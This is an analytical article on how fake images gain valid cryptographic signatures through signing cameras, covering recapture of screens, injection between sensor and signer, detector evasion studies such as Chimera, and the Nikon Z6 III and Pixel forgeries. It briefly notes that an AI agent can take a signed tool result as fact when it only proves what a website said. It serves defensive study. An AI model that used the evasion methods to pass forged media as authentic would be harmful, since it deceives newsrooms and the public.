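# Trusted-sensor laundering in cameras, robots and AI agents

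## What a signed observation proves

Trusted-sensor laundering is a failure in which an untrusted input passes through a trusted capture device and comes out looking authentic. A capture device, such as a camera, a GPS receiver or an AI agent's browsing tool, turns an outside input into a record that others rely on. Some of these devices attach a cryptographic signature to each record, so that anyone can later check which device made it and whether it has changed since. A signed observation is the record together with its signature. It can pass every check even if the thing observed was fake.

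Suppose somebody displays a fake, computer-generated picture of a bridge collapse on a large television and photographs the screen with a signing camera. The camera is genuine, its key has never leaked, and nobody alters the file afterwards. A newspaper's picture desk then checks the file with a verification program. The program correctly reports that the signature is valid, that the certificate leads back to the camera's manufacturer, and that the pixels have not changed since signing, even though the bridge never collapsed.

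The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) publishes a standard for attaching signed histories to media files. Its security guidance gives almost the same example, a photo of an image on a high-definition television, and calls the result "technically valid and realistic". A viewer without further context would take it for a picture of a real event. This trick is usually called recapture.

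### The chain from the scene to the reader

The chain behind a signed photograph starts with the world, meaning whatever is in front of the device. The world gives off a signal, in this case light, which the sensor turns into digital data. The data travels through wiring and image-processing software to the signer, the chip or program that holds the key. The signer produces the record, a file with a signature attached. The record then travels, often through several intermediaries, to a reader, which may be a person or another program.

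Cryptography protects data very well, but only from the signer onward. The signing chip receives the scene as numbers, and it has no way to distinguish a real bridge from a television showing one. The same chain applies to other devices. For a GPS receiver, the signal is radio from satellites, and for an agent's browsing tool, a web page takes the place of the scene.

A version of this problem arose in arms control decades ago. In *How to Insure That Data Acquired to Verify Treaty Compliance Are Trustworthy* (1988), Gustavus Simmons described work at Sandia National Laboratories on sensors that report whether a country is complying with a treaty. The host country and the monitoring country each presume that the other will cheat, yet both have to trust the same data. Sandia linked two or more private authentication channels so that each party has to trust only the part it contributed. All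 the parties would have to collude to forge a record undetected, no data has to be kept secret from anyone, and outside arbiters can verify that the data are authentic. Simmons called this a complete technical solution, but he assumed a working data acquisition system, which left forging, altering or retransmitting the data as the only ways to deceive. If the host fed the sensor a false signal, the scheme would still authenticate the resulting data.

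The other source of the idea is the "analog hole" in copy protection. However strongly a studio encrypts a film, the film must become light and sound before anyone can watch it, and a recorder can capture both. *How Relevant is the Turing Test in the Age of Sophisbots?* (Boneh, Grotto and colleagues, 2019) applies the term to signing cameras. If someone plays an unsigned deepfake on a screen and records the screen with an approved camera, the camera signs the result. Re-recording therefore adds a credential to the content, rather than removing a restriction as it does in copy protection.

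### Hashes, signatures and the manifest

A hash function turns a file of any length into a short string of fixed length. Changing one pixel changes the string, and nobody can feasibly construct a second file with the same string. To sign a file, the signer combines its hash with a private key that only the signer holds. Anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the holder of the private key signed exactly this file. A certificate is an authority's signed statement of who owns a public key. Certificates form chains, so a camera's certificate can be traced to its manufacturer and from there to an authority on the verifier's list of trusted authorities. If a private key leaks, the authority can withdraw its trust in the key, which is called revocation.

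C2PA arranges these parts into a structure called a manifest, known to the public as a Content Credential. It records provenance, which a white paper from C2PA (2025) defines as the facts about the history of a piece of digital content. The core of a manifest has three layers. Assertions are individual statements about the file, such as the device that captured it, the edits somebody made, or the hash that ties the manifest to the file's pixels. The claim gathers references to the assertions into one structure, and the claim signature covers that claim. If someone alters the bridge picture, its hash no longer matches. If someone alters the capture time in an assertion, the assertion no longer matches the claim, and if they rewrite the claim to fit, the signature fails. C2PA acknowledges that the design does not protect against removal of the whole manifest, so a missing manifest is poor evidence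 of a fake.

A signature makes an assertion tamper-evident but does not make it true. C2PA's *Content Credentials* (2026), version 2.3 of its technical specification, includes a guiding principle that the standard should not judge provenance data "good" or "bad". Under the specification, a validator establishes that the assertions belong to the file, are correctly formed and have not been tampered with. A valid signature may not name a person either. Since version 2.0, C2PA has based its trust model on the software or hardware that generates and signs claims and left human identity to optional assertions, so a picture desk that learns which camera signed a photograph may learn nothing about who was holding it.

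### "Says" and "controls"

*A Logic of Authentication* (Burrows, Abadi and Needham, 1990) gives a notation and rules for working out what a party to an exchange may believe on receiving a message. Inferring a fact from a signature takes three steps.

1. If the reader believes that K is Q's public key, and sees a message X signed with the matching private key, the reader may believe that Q once said X.
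2. If the reader also believes that X is fresh, meaning that nobody sent it before the present exchange, the reader may believe that Q still believes X.
3. If the reader believes that Q controls X, meaning that Q is an authority on the matter, the reader may believe X.

The last step is the jurisdiction rule. Abadi, Burrows and colleagues, in *A Calculus for Access Control in Distributed Systems* (1993), boiled it down further. They let a key itself count as a speaker: "K says s" holds when a message that checks out under K asserts s. "Says" is a term of art here and implies no mind behind the key. They then defined "K controls s" as shorthand for "if K says s, then s". So from

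K says s, and K controls s,

infer s.

All the cryptography in a camera goes into the first premise. The second is a decision about trust, and it always concerns a particular statement s. For the bridge photograph, three statements matter, each stronger than the one before:

- b: these bytes reached the signer.
- p: my sensor read these pixels.
- e: this bridge collapsed.

If the manufacturer builds the camera well, the reader can reasonably accept "K controls p" and combine it with "K says p" to derive p. The reader cannot derive e the same way, because the manufacturer did not and could not give the key authority over whether a bridge collapsed. The only other way to derive e is to add the premise "if p, then e", which means that if the sensor read these pixels, the event took place. The photographed television is a counterexample, since p is true and e is false. A reader who concludes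 from a valid signature that a bridge collapsed has assumed this premise without noticing.

Writing the event into the manifest does not help. *Calculi for Access Control*, a set of lecture slides by Abadi, works through a case with two files. B has authority over whether it is safe to delete file 1, and A speaks for B. A then says that both file 1 and file 2 are safe to delete. The rules yield the conclusion only for file 1, because nobody granted authority over file 2. Similarly, if a camera manifest included a caption about the collapse, the reader would be entitled to accept the statement about pixels but not the caption.

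To accept a relayed statement, the reader must apply the rule twice. In the logic, "A quoting B" represents speaker A reporting what B has said. Lampson, Abadi and colleagues (1992), in *Authentication in Distributed Systems*, warn that this does not show B said it, since A "could be mistaken or lying". If an agent's browsing tool uses key K to sign a report that website W states s, the record has the form "K says (W says s)". If K controls statements about what W says, the reader may conclude that W says s. To conclude that s is true, the reader also needs W to control s, which depends on the website and not on how carefully the tool's key is protected.

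The 1990 logic explicitly covers only the beliefs of trustworthy parties, so it does not address a stolen key or a dishonest manufacturer. The bridge camera case falls within its scope because the camera correctly reports what its sensor read. The laundering therefore succeeds even if everyone who signs is honest, as the logic assumes.

A trusted timestamp on the photograph proves when it was signed, but not when the event it shows took place. If the television had been showing real footage of a collapse from ten years ago, the new photograph would still correctly carry today's date.

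### Integrity levels and endorsement

A second body of theory concerns how trust should move through a system as data pass from one program to the next. K. J. Biba set out what is now called the Biba model in MITRE's *Integrity Considerations for Secure Computer Systems* (1977), a report that came out of work on a secure computer for the US Air Force. Secrecy rules already governed who could read what. Biba wanted rules against sabotage, and gave every program and piece of data an integrity level based on the damage that improper modification could do.

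Under his strict policy a program may read only data at its own level or above, and may modify only data at its own level or below. Suppose a program s reads an object o₁ and then writes an object o₂. Writing il for integrity level, the two rules give

il(o₂) ≤ il(s) ≤ il(o₁).

If this holds at every step of a path, the data at the end never rank higher than the data at the start. A photograph would then rank no higher than the scene it came from, and a scene that anyone may have arranged has the lowest rank.

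The strict policy is useless for a camera because a high-integrity camera could never observe the untrusted world, which is its purpose. Biba's "low-water mark" policy lets a program read anything but drops its integrity level to that of the least trusted data it has read. The camera's level would drop at the first exposure, and MITRE noted that a program in this state can recover only by starting afresh. An unenforced variant only records, for each piece of data, the lowest level of information that could have gone into it. This record is close to a modern trust label, which travels with data and indicates how far to trust the source.

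Signing cameras resemble the report's third option, the "ring" policy. Under this policy, a program may read data of any level and still write at its own, but it is responsible for validating what it reads. A camera that signs whatever its sensor delivers skips that validation.

A system has to be able to raise its trust in some data, or it could not learn anything from outside. In *Information Integrity Policies*, Li, Mao and Zdancewic start from the strictest rule, noninterference. Let a program f take a tainted input a and an untainted input b, and return a tainted output c and an untainted output d. The program is noninterfering if, whenever f(a, b) = (c, d), replacing a with any other a′ gives f(a′, b) = (c′, d) for some c′. In other words, changing the tainted input can change only the tainted output. A program under this rule can never let data from the internet affect anything it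 trusts, which they say is usually too restrictive in practice.

Endorsement is a deliberate step that relabels tainted data as untainted, perhaps after some check. Askarov and Myers (2011) describe it as letting untrusted information intentionally affect trusted information or decisions. Li and colleagues give a correct digital signature as an example of such a check. That check is sound against tampering on the network. But if the signer was a camera, the verified file is only as good as what the camera took in, which the signature check does not test.

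Trusted-sensor laundering is endorsement without a check. The data are trusted more because they passed through the device, although nobody has tested the property the reader will rely on. The picture desk checked the bridge photograph thoroughly, but it checked only the file. Li and colleagues also show why software alone is unlikely to catch the mistake. Their label systems stop a party from endorsing data on someone else's authority, but a party with sufficient authority can still endorse the wrong thing, and a camera has full authority over its own signature.

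They suggest strengthening integrity with a test φ, where φ(a) is true when the data a are good, and they require that a computer be able to evaluate φ. This is easy for an array index, where φ checks whether the number is within bounds. For a photograph, φ would have to check something like "a real scene produced this", and the pixels alone may not be enough to tell. Boneh and colleagues thought it would most likely be difficult to detect a recaptured video from traces of the screen without other clues, such as a signed location. Experiments have since measured how difficult recapture is to detect.

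Under the specification, the camera signs a statement about a file, and any endorsement of the picture comes from the reader. A defender of the standard could therefore object that the signature is not an endorsement. That objection is less convincing given that people buy signing cameras so that readers will believe their pictures.

### Identity and behavior in attestation

Engineers often propose attestation as a remedy, in which hardware signs a statement about which device or program is running or produced some data. *Semantic Remote Attestation* (Haldar, Chandra and Franz, 2004) describes the standard method. A small hardware module holds a private key that an authority has certified. When the machine starts, the module hashes the first layer of software and compares the result with a stored value before handing over control. That layer checks the next in the same way, and so on up to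 the operating system. Each layer signs a hash of the layer above it together with that layer's public key. When a remote party requests an application's identity, the operating system signs a hash of the application. The remote party then receives the whole chain of certificates and compares the hashes with a list of software it approves.

Attestation shows the remote party which program is running. Haldar and colleagues regard this as the method's most critical shortcoming, because the remote party wanted to know how the program would behave. An attested program can have bugs or act maliciously, so confidence in its behavior rests on trust in the vendor. They add that ordinary attestation can convey nothing about the program's state while it runs, or about "the properties of the input it is acting upon". For a camera, the missing information about input matters most. Somebody can photograph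 a television screen while the approved firmware runs correctly, and attestation can show only that the firmware was running.

Their own proposal goes further by having a trusted virtual machine, a software layer that runs other programs and can inspect them, attest to what a program does and to properties of its input. This would help against faulty software. But the virtual machine processes its input only as data, so it could confirm that an image had the right format and arrived through the right interface without establishing anything about the bridge.

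Attestation makes "K controls p" easier to accept, because a camera running unmodified firmware is more likely to sign only what its sensor read. It does not strengthen the inference from p to e.

### Where the chain fails

The chain can fail in front of the sensor, between the sensor and the signer, or between the record and the reader.

Someone puts a false scene or signal in front of the sensor. Examples include the photographed television, prints, projections, the optical illusions that C2PA mentions in the same passage, and counterfeit satellite signals sent to a GPS receiver. Statement p is true and e is false. Every component works correctly, so the failure leaves no trace in the cryptography. Revocation is also poorly suited to this case, because the key never leaked and the camera is not defective.

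In an injection attack, someone inserts data between the sensor and the signer that the sensor never read. C2PA describes an attacker who puts their own data between a camera's lens and its processor, so that the camera signs fake images. Here b is true and p is false, because the bytes reached the signer but did not come from the sensor. The signature is still valid, and attestation can still pass if the attacker left the attested software unchanged. Unlike in recapture, the device has failed to do something its manufacturer promised. Engineers can shorten the path between sensor and signer, and an authority can revoke the key once somebody discovers the breach. C2PA's rules for handling keys and software affect how easy such a breach is.

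A reader can come away from an accurate record believing something it never contained. Sometimes an attacker causes this. C2PA lists manifests that use look-alike characters to confuse readers, and manifest data that a badly written web viewer would execute as code, letting the attacker change what the viewer displays. But much of this misreading happens without an attacker. A website that reduces a manifest to a tick mark removes the distinction between p and e, and a hurried editor can overlook it even with the full manifest on screen. An AI agent can make a similar mistake by taking the text returned by a tool call as fact, even when every field in the call's signed receipt is correct.

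These failures can also reinforce one another. C2PA worries that frequent spoofing, even when the specification is not directly at fault, would make people tire of checking credentials and eventually abandon the technology. Photographers whose signed pictures are genuine would then also lose the benefit of their signatures.

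## False scenes in front of an honest camera

Recapture, the trick in the bridge example, works with a screen, a print or a projection, and for both photographs and video. The television emits light in the pattern of the fake picture and the sensor measures that light correctly, so the camera signs a true record of what its sensor read.

The signed metadata is usually true as well. The timestamp records when somebody photographed the television, the location is where the television stood, and the exposure settings are the ones the camera used. The reader's mistake is to assume that these facts describe the bridge. *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (2026) identifies only two security claims in C2PA's specifications, both about tampering. Apple (2026) similarly promises only that a photograph taken in its new verified-photograph mode accurately shows what the iPhone's sensor captured.

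True metadata can sometimes expose a recapture. If a photo of a collapsed bridge carries the coordinates of a suburban living room, a picture editor can easily spot the mismatch. But Liu, Farrukh and colleagues (2025) point out in *Scoop* that time and place help only when the content suggests a time or place. Correct coordinates can even support a false claim. Someone could photograph a life-size cardboard cutout of a celebrity at a real address, and the signed location would make it more believable that the celebrity was there.

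Liu and colleagues call a recapture misleading if viewers cannot tell that the camera captured a display, and malicious if somebody also crafted the content to deceive. A photograph that shows the edges of the television is not misleading. A fan who fills the picture with a televised football match may mislead people without meaning to. Software can look for a display but not for intent, so a person still has to judge whether a detected recapture was meant to deceive.

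People are bad at spotting misleading recaptures. Liu and colleagues showed 43 adults eight original photographs and eight recaptures taken from large, high-quality televisions, and asked which were which. The participants got 50.15% right, about the same as guessing, even though, unlike a newspaper reader, they knew that some of the pictures were recaptures.

### How recapture removes the traces of a fake

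Image generators leave statistical traces, such as regularities in the noise or the finest detail. Editing software leaves others, such as compression marks that differ between a pasted object and its background. Many of these traces are only a few pixels in size, and recapture overwrites detail that small. The television turns the pixels into light, the lens blurs neighboring points together, and the sensor samples the result on a different grid. The camera then adds its own noise, sharpening and compression, so a forensic tool that examines the new file finds the marks of a real camera.

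In *Bridging the Gap Between Ideal and Real-world Evaluation*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested 17 detectors of AI-generated images on 10,000 real and 10,000 generated images, before and after recapturing them with a scanner or camera. They scanned some as prints, photographed others as prints, and photographed the rest on screens or projections, in equal shares. After recapture, 16 of the 17 detectors caught fewer fakes. The share of generated images caught by DIRE fell from 89.7% to 1.4%, and the share caught by DNF fell from 90.6% to 0.05%. Both still labeled about 99% or more of the real images correctly, but only because they now labeled almost every image real.

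Those figures pool all four treatments, so they do not isolate the effect of a screen. *Through the Lens* (2025) covers screens alone. It reports that deepfake detectors lose accuracy on videos filmed from a display, and that the loss varies with the display and the phone.

Errors in the scene itself, such as an impossible shadow, can remain visible after a picture is photographed again. A detector called AIDE, which relies partly on what a picture shows, caught 79.0% of the fakes before re-digitization and 76.0% after it. In the study by Li, Wang and colleagues, human participants also did worse, recognizing 65% of generated everyday scenes in their original form and 42% after re-digitization. For wars, disasters, politics and similar subjects, the category where the bridge picture belongs, the figures were 46% and 29%.

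### What gives a recapture away

Recapture leaves its own marks, and a separate family of detectors is designed to find them. The best-known mark is moiré, the wavy bands produced when the image of a screen's pixel grid interferes with the sensor's grid of light-sensitive cells. The bands depend on the spacing of both grids and on how the camera is positioned, so a detector trained on one pair of devices may miss the bands from another. Sood, Natgunanathan and colleagues (2026) note in *Mitigating S-RAHA* that high-resolution and OLED displays also leave weaker traces.

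Prints lack a screen's pixel grid, so detectors use surface texture instead, which varies with the material and the printing process. *Receipt Replay OOD* (Vinogradov, 2026) gives the example of identity documents, which are made of secure paper or polycarbonate and printed by offset, inkjet, dye-sublimation or laser engraving. Each process looks different up close. Training a detector on a laboratory's color photocopies covers little of this range.

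Lighting and sharpness are less specific signs of a screen. A screen produces its own light, which can leave uneven brightness, shifted colors and traces of flicker. Edges soften because the picture has gone through a camera twice. Ordinary photographs can have these features too. Sood and colleagues found that their false alarms clustered in pictures with fluorescent or LED lighting, reflective surfaces, or the blurred background of a close-up. *Chimera* (Park, Vilesov and colleagues, 2025) reports that recapture detectors in early experiments tended to flag any out-of-focus photograph, whether or not it showed a screen.

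Depth is a more robust cue because it depends on the shape of the scene, and a television screen stays flat however sharp its picture is. But many genuine subjects are flat too, and the camera needs a way to measure distance.

### Unfamiliar screens and objects

Recapture detectors often report high accuracy on test images that resemble their training images. Sood and colleagues built a detector to run on phones, using 1,500 original photographs and 1,500 recaptures from LCD and OLED screens. They trained it on 70% of the images and held back 450 for the final test, where it classified 98.9% correctly. It wrongly flagged 1.8% of the originals and missed 0.9% of the recaptures, and the misses involved high-end OLED displays. But the test used older phones, such as the iPhone 12 and the Galaxy S21, and its images came from the same collection as the training images. The researchers say the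 detector needs further validation on other cameras and on printed photographs.

In a harsher test, Vinogradov trained three detectors on photographs of identity documents and of screens showing such documents, then tried them on 497 genuine photographs and 804 recaptures of shop receipts. He scored them by ROC AUC, the chance that a detector rates a randomly chosen recapture as more suspicious than a randomly chosen original. Guessing would score about 50, and a perfect detector would score 100.

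On the familiar documents, all three detectors scored between 87 and 90. On the receipts, a network trained from scratch fell from 89.5 to 47.8, slightly worse than guessing. A second, pretrained on a large general image collection, fell from 88.5 to 65.3. The third, which used the general-purpose vision model DINOv2, fell only from 87.1 to 82.2. It had scored lowest on the familiar documents, so those scores did not predict which detector would hold up best on the receipts. The benchmark is small and consists mainly of black-and-white receipts, so the exact figures may not carry over to news photographs.

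A detector in a signing camera will usually face material it was not trained on. In their conference slides, Liu and colleagues object that most detectors depend on knowing the display medium and the camera in advance, although the attacker chooses both. Many of the screen detectors they reviewed need training on the exact display panel. Manufacturers release new panels too quickly for anyone to keep a training set of them up to date, and that set would still leave out projectors and posters.

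### Scoop: comparing apparent depth with measured depth

Scoop, the system that Liu and colleagues propose, does not target a particular kind of display. It needs a time-of-flight sensor, which emits light and calculates distances from the reflections. Some phones already have one.

1. When somebody takes a picture, the camera also records a map of measured distances and includes it in the signed provenance.
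2. On the viewer's side, a machine-learning model estimates a second depth map from the picture alone.
3. The software divides the measured map into surfaces and compares each one with the same region of the estimated map, allowing for noise and small misalignments.
4. It highlights in red any region where the two maps disagree.

A photograph of a bare wall passes because the model estimates a flat surface and the sensor measures one. When the television shows the bridge, the model estimates a river receding into the distance, but the sensor measures a panel a few meters away. Liu and colleagues found that every depth-estimation model they tried made this mistake when the television's frame was out of view. Scoop depends on the mistake because the mismatch reveals the display.

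The researchers built their own test set because existing collections with depth data contained few or no recaptures. It has 122 scenes, of which 78 are recaptures and 44 are harmless. Each scene was captured as a photograph and a video on two phones. The displays were an 85-inch LCD television, a 77-inch OLED, a 65-inch mini-LED, a projector and several cardboard cutouts. Some scenes mixed real objects with displayed ones.

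| Version of Scoop | Misleading recaptures caught | Harmless scenes flagged |
|---|---|---|
| iPhone 14 Pro | 94.8% | about 2% |
| iPhone 14 Pro, lower depth resolution | 90.9% | 17.8% |
| Samsung Galaxy S20 Plus | 74.0% | 17.8% |

The paper gives the iPhone's false-alarm rate as 0.02%, which is almost certainly a mistake, because a single false alarm in 44 harmless scenes would be about 2%. The Samsung phone has a different type of depth sensor, which works poorly when light bounces around a scene, and Liu and colleagues could not calibrate it as well as Apple had calibrated the iPhone's. On the 16 photographs from the user study, the iPhone version caught all eight recaptures and wrongly flagged one original. The study's participants had caught 44% of the recaptures.

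The iPhone version's accuracy depends on a slow comparison of the two maps, which took 69 seconds per photograph on average on a server processor, after a powerful graphics card had estimated the depth. Lowering the resolution cut the comparison to about three seconds but raised false alarms to nearly one in five harmless scenes. The full-resolution map added 648 kilobytes to each photograph, about 27% of its size. On the Samsung phone, taking a photograph with depth used 56% more energy. Liu and colleagues had not optimized the comparison software, and they suggest that a server could run the check once and attach the result to the file.

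Scoop cannot check every scene. The phones' sensors reach only about eight meters, which is enough to measure a television in a living room but not a real bridge across a valley. Scoop also cannot detect a doctored contract on a screen, because a real contract is also flat. Liu and colleagues also exclude displays with a custom three-dimensional shape, and they had no curved displays to test.

Sony already sells a depth check for news photography. According to Sony's *Camera Authenticity Solution*, a digital signature alone cannot distinguish a real three-dimensional subject from a picture on a high-definition monitor, so its cameras also record depth information along the same optical axis as the image. As of May 2026, ten models supported signed still images and eleven supported signed video, though one of the video cameras, the PXW-Z300, lacks the depth check. Only verifiers who subscribe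 to Sony's service can use the check. Sony describes its accuracy as high but gives no error rate, so a picture desk would have to trust the claim and could not dispute it the way anyone can dispute Scoop's figures.

### Chimera: passing two kinds of detector at once

A newsroom without depth data could still run two programs on each signed picture, one to look for signs of AI generation and one for signs of recapture. A recaptured fake would have to get past both, and the faker couldn't retouch it after the shot without invalidating the signature. Park and colleagues built an attack called Chimera to see whether a fake could pass anyway. It prepares the image before the camera photographs it. They assumed an attacker who can choose the camera and the display but cannot see inside the detectors or forge a signature.

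They tested three recapture detectors trained on public collections and on pictures from the attacker's own camera and screen, a setup that favored the defense. The table gives the results for fakes shown on a MacBook and photographed with an iPhone.

| Recapture detector | Ordinary recaptured fakes caught | Chimera fakes caught |
|---|---|---|
| TwoB_DCT | 96.3% | 47.2% |
| TwoB_DWT | 95.2% | 28.3% |
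| MoireDet | 81.0% | 4.5% |

The original fakes were pictures of cats, horses and churches from an older image generator, StyleGAN2. Park and colleagues also tried the attack on synthetic faces without adapting it to them. They tested several versions of the three detectors, and every version caught a smaller share of Chimera's recaptures (7% to 79%) than of ordinary ones (41% to 93%).

The deepfake detectors lost accuracy mainly because of the recapture itself. FatFormer, the better of the two, caught 96.3% of the fakes as digital files, 72.3% after an ordinary recapture from the laptop and 66.3% after Chimera. With a different camera and an LG monitor, it caught 66.2% after an ordinary recapture and 46.5% after Chimera. UnivDetect caught only 42.0% of the digital files. It did slightly better on Chimera's images than on ordinary recaptures, so Chimera does not evade every detector better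 than an ordinary recapture does.

Park and colleagues then required each fake to pass both FatFormer and TwoB_DCT. Fewer than 1% of ordinary recaptured fakes passed both, compared with about 14% of those made with Chimera in the best case for the attacker. The detectors still stopped most of the fakes, but any that got through had a valid signature and had passed two tests, so they would seem more thoroughly checked than most genuine photographs.

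When Park and colleagues trained UnivDetect further on recaptured images, it caught only about six percentage points more of the recaptured fakes. Recapture detectors that they trained on Chimera's own output recognized Chimera images from the same screen but not from a different one, the same weakness Vinogradov found with receipts. They also suggest that cameras could watch for an unusual number of recaptures, although they expect more efficient attacks to get around that. They put most hope in depth sensing, because their attack changes how a display looks but leaves it flat. They did not test this, and Liu and colleagues did not test Scoop on Chimera's images.

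### Casual and determined fakers

Recapture detection works fairly well against someone who photographs whatever screen is at hand. The resulting images show ordinary moiré and softened edges, and the pair of detectors in the Chimera experiments let through fewer than 1% of these attempts. They would let through more from a screen they had not been trained on. A good depth sensor would catch much of what they miss.

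An alarm is weaker evidence than these rates suggest, because most signed photographs are presumably honest. Suppose a picture desk receives 1,000 signed photographs, ten of which are misleading recaptures. At the iPhone version's rates, Scoop would catch nine or ten of them and also flag about 20 honest pictures. At the Samsung version's rates, it would catch about seven and flag about 176 honest ones. Liu and colleagues present Scoop as an aid that highlights where a viewer should look, and at these rates it could hardly be more than that. They have not yet tested whether viewers use the highlights well.

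Many casual fakers don't need recapture. In *AMMEBA*, Dufour, Pathak and colleagues (2024) analyzed claims from 135,838 fact checks and found that the most common image manipulation was a false claim about what a picture showed, often with the picture unmodified. Their data end in November 2023, and AI-generated images have become much easier to make since, so the proportions may have shifted. A genuine photograph of a different collapsed bridge would pass every test in this section. The faker would need to recapture it only to get a new signature and today's date.

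A determined faker can choose an unfamiliar display, test the picture against publicly available detectors, and send only what passes. The 14% pass rate is less reassuring when the faker can retry, because one success is enough. If each attempt had an independent 14% chance of passing, the chance of at least one success in ten attempts would be 1 − 0.86¹⁰, or about 78%. This is only a rough guide, since real attempts are unlikely to be independent. Depth checks have also failed. In a later public demonstration, *Breaking Infrared Recapture Detection*, a recaptured image passed Scoop with no regions highlighted.

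Recapture detection forces a faker to do physical work for each picture, which rules out the mass production that makes purely digital fakes cheap. This protection is substantial for routine news pictures but much weaker for a single image that could move a market or start a war. A faker with enough money could also stage the event with real objects and actors, and a recapture detector would miss this because there would be no screen or print to find.

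## False data between the sensor and the signature

A faker who uses injection avoids most of the physical work of recapture, because the outside data enter the camera behind the lens, already in digital form. An injected file need not have moiré or softened edges, since it does not have to be photographed from a display.

### From the sensor to the signing key

A camera's sensor measures light at millions of points and outputs a grid of raw numbers. An image processor turns the grid into a picture by working out the color at each point, reducing noise, adjusting brightness and compressing the result. Software controls this process and may merge several frames into one. Dedicated cameras use the manufacturer's firmware for this, while phones use a camera app running on a general-purpose operating system. The software then builds the manifest and sends the claim to the signer.

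Even for a genuine photograph, the signed file does not match the sensor's raw output bit for bit, so the signing component cannot check a picture by comparing the two. The claim it receives identifies the picture by a hash, and the hash of a fake looks like any other. The meaning of the signature therefore depends on all the software that can send data to the signing component, including features designed without security in mind.

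C2PA points out that its certificates use the same established technology as secure websites and signed PDF files. But while a website's owner wants to keep the site's key from strangers, a camera's owner may be the one who wants a false signature, and can work on the device in private for as long as it takes.

### The Nikon Z6 III

Nikon added C2PA signing to the Z6 III, a mirrorless camera, in a firmware update on August 27, 2025. Nikon presented the function as protection for people and businesses against falsified and manipulated images. Photographers could request a certificate through Nikon's cloud service and load it onto the camera. The function was in beta, but the public could use it.

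Within about a week, the photographer Adam Horshack got the camera to sign a picture it had not taken. PetaPixel's *Nikon Z6 III’s C2PA Functionality Has a Significant Security Vulnerability* traces the flaw to a multiple-exposure feature that blends several frames into one. The feature accepted an image from a second camera without an active signing function, and the Z6 III signed the blend despite contributing nothing visible to it. The picture, a graphic with the words "Hacked by Horshack!", passed the online check offered by the Content Authenticity Initiative, an industry group that promotes C2PA.

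That first picture had passed through the second camera's lens. But according to PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone*, Horshack later got the camera to sign an AI-generated image of a pug flying an airplane. The signed picture was an exact digital copy of the original, not a photograph of a screen.

Horshack used the camera's multiple-exposure feature, which he described as a "soft target". He did not touch the cryptography, and the private key never leaked. Multiple exposure is an old artistic technique, and it is useful to be able to include an existing picture as one of the frames. That option became a security hole only when the camera started signing the output.

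Nikon confirmed the problem on September 4 and suspended the service. It then told registered users that it would invalidate every certificate issued since the launch and that the credentials on their images no longer proved provenance. Photographers who had used the function honestly lost their credentials too. Nikon also switched off its own online verification for all its cameras, according to heise online's *Photo news*.

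A camera lost its certificate only when it next synchronized with Nikon's cloud, so one that stayed offline could keep signing. Revocation also works only if validators, the programs that verify credentials, check for it. Horshack found that the available tools did not do so by default. When he forced the check, his pictures failed, as they should have. He asked the developers of one validation tool to change the default and said Nikon had done everything it could.

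Months later, some validators still did not report the revocation. *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media*, which dates the revocation to November 2025, compares two validators that C2PA lists as conforming. Adobe's validator reported the signature on Horshack's AI image as valid and Verifieddit reported it as invalid, but neither mentioned the revocation.

heise online judged that the actual damage was probably minor, because few people used the credentials yet and the extent of the problem took weeks to become known. It suggested that the companies behind the standard check one another's new firmware for such gaps, even if that delays a product.

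The feature itself looks easy to repair. PetaPixel suggested that the camera refuse unsigned frames in this mode, and Horshack suggested that it stop signing multiple exposures. The service was still disabled a year later, according to Nikon Rumors' *Nikon Image Space is no more* (2026). Nikon Rumors' *Nikon Z6III firmware update version 2.01 released* (2026), from October, lists several fixes for burst photography and older lenses but nothing about C2PA. Either the repair is larger than it looked, or it is no longer a priority.

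### Assurance levels and the Pixel 10

C2PA runs a conformance program that grades products by how well they protect their signatures. The Content Authenticity Initiative's *C2PA conformance program* defines this grade, the assurance level, as the degree of confidence that the claims a product signs reflect its intended behavior. The program has two levels so far and sets a maximum for each product based on its overall security design. The certificate authority writes a level into each signing certificate, and an individual device may receive a lower level than its product's maximum.

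In September 2025, Google announced that the camera app on its Pixel 10 phones had reached Level 2, the highest. Google's account of the design, by Lynch and Hanna (2025), in *How Pixel and Android are bringing a new level of trust*, relies on attestation:

1. Google's certificate authority uses the phone's attestation to confirm that the phone is genuine, that it started an approved version of Android, and how recently it received security patches.
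2. The attestation also identifies the app that requested a signing key, so the authority can refuse an unregistered app.
3. The authority confirms that the key was created inside the Titan M2, a separate security chip that strongly resists attempts to extract keys. Only then does it issue a certificate.

Each key signs only one picture, because reusing a key would let anyone link a photo that the phone's owner posted anonymously to one posted under a real name. The phone also keeps a trusted clock, isolated from the one the user can change, so it can timestamp a photo without an internet connection.

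Google wants people to ask whether a file carries verifiable proof of how it was made, instead of sorting media into "AI" and "not AI". If people do this, a forged credential does more harm, because it puts a fake in the trusted category. Lynch and Hanna acknowledge that the security of any claim depends on the integrity of the app and the operating system, which both need current security patches.

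### A forged Pixel photograph

In August 2026, the security researcher David Buchanan demonstrated a failure of that integrity in *C2PA Cameras Do Not Survive Contact With Reality*. He published an AI-generated image that a C2PA verification site reported as an unedited photograph from the Pixel Camera app. He also posted a video that YouTube wrongly labeled as captured with a camera.

If an owner unlocks the phone to install a modified operating system, the attestation shows it, and Google refuses to issue signing certificates. But if somebody takes control of the running system through a security flaw, the attestation is still accurate, because the phone is still locked, it started from the manufacturer's software, and its latest update is still installed. Google's servers therefore keep issuing certificates to it.

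The security chip kept the key from leaving, as designed. Buchanan didn't need to extract the key, because anyone who controls the phone's software can send the chip any data and get back a valid signature. In 2004, Haldar and colleagues pointed out this blind spot about running programs.

Buchanan first gained control through a physical attack on the hardware. By the time he published, software flaws allowed the same control over fully updated Pixels without special equipment. He wrote that the relevant companies had known about the problems for at least 90 days. He names the Pixel 8a and 9a as phones on which he tested the software route, but Google's announcement concerned the Pixel 10, so a named test on that model would be better evidence. He argues that the weakness affects C2PA camera apps across Android, which is plausible because they rely on the same kind of attestation.

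Google apparently removed the label from his YouTube video the same day, and he replaced the link with another forgery. Google also kept extending the technology. By September 2, its Messages app could show the credentials of photos, videos and audio that people receive, according to *Google Messages just made it easier to spot AI-edited photos* (Sood, 2026).

Google's privacy design makes it harder to invalidate all the forgeries from one device. Nikon could revoke a camera's certificate and so withdraw trust from every picture signed with it. On a Pixel 10, revoking the certificate of a known forgery would affect only that file. Google presumably could not trace other forgeries from the same phone either, because it designed the system so that nobody, including Google itself, can link one user's pictures to each other.

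### The formal analysis of C2PA

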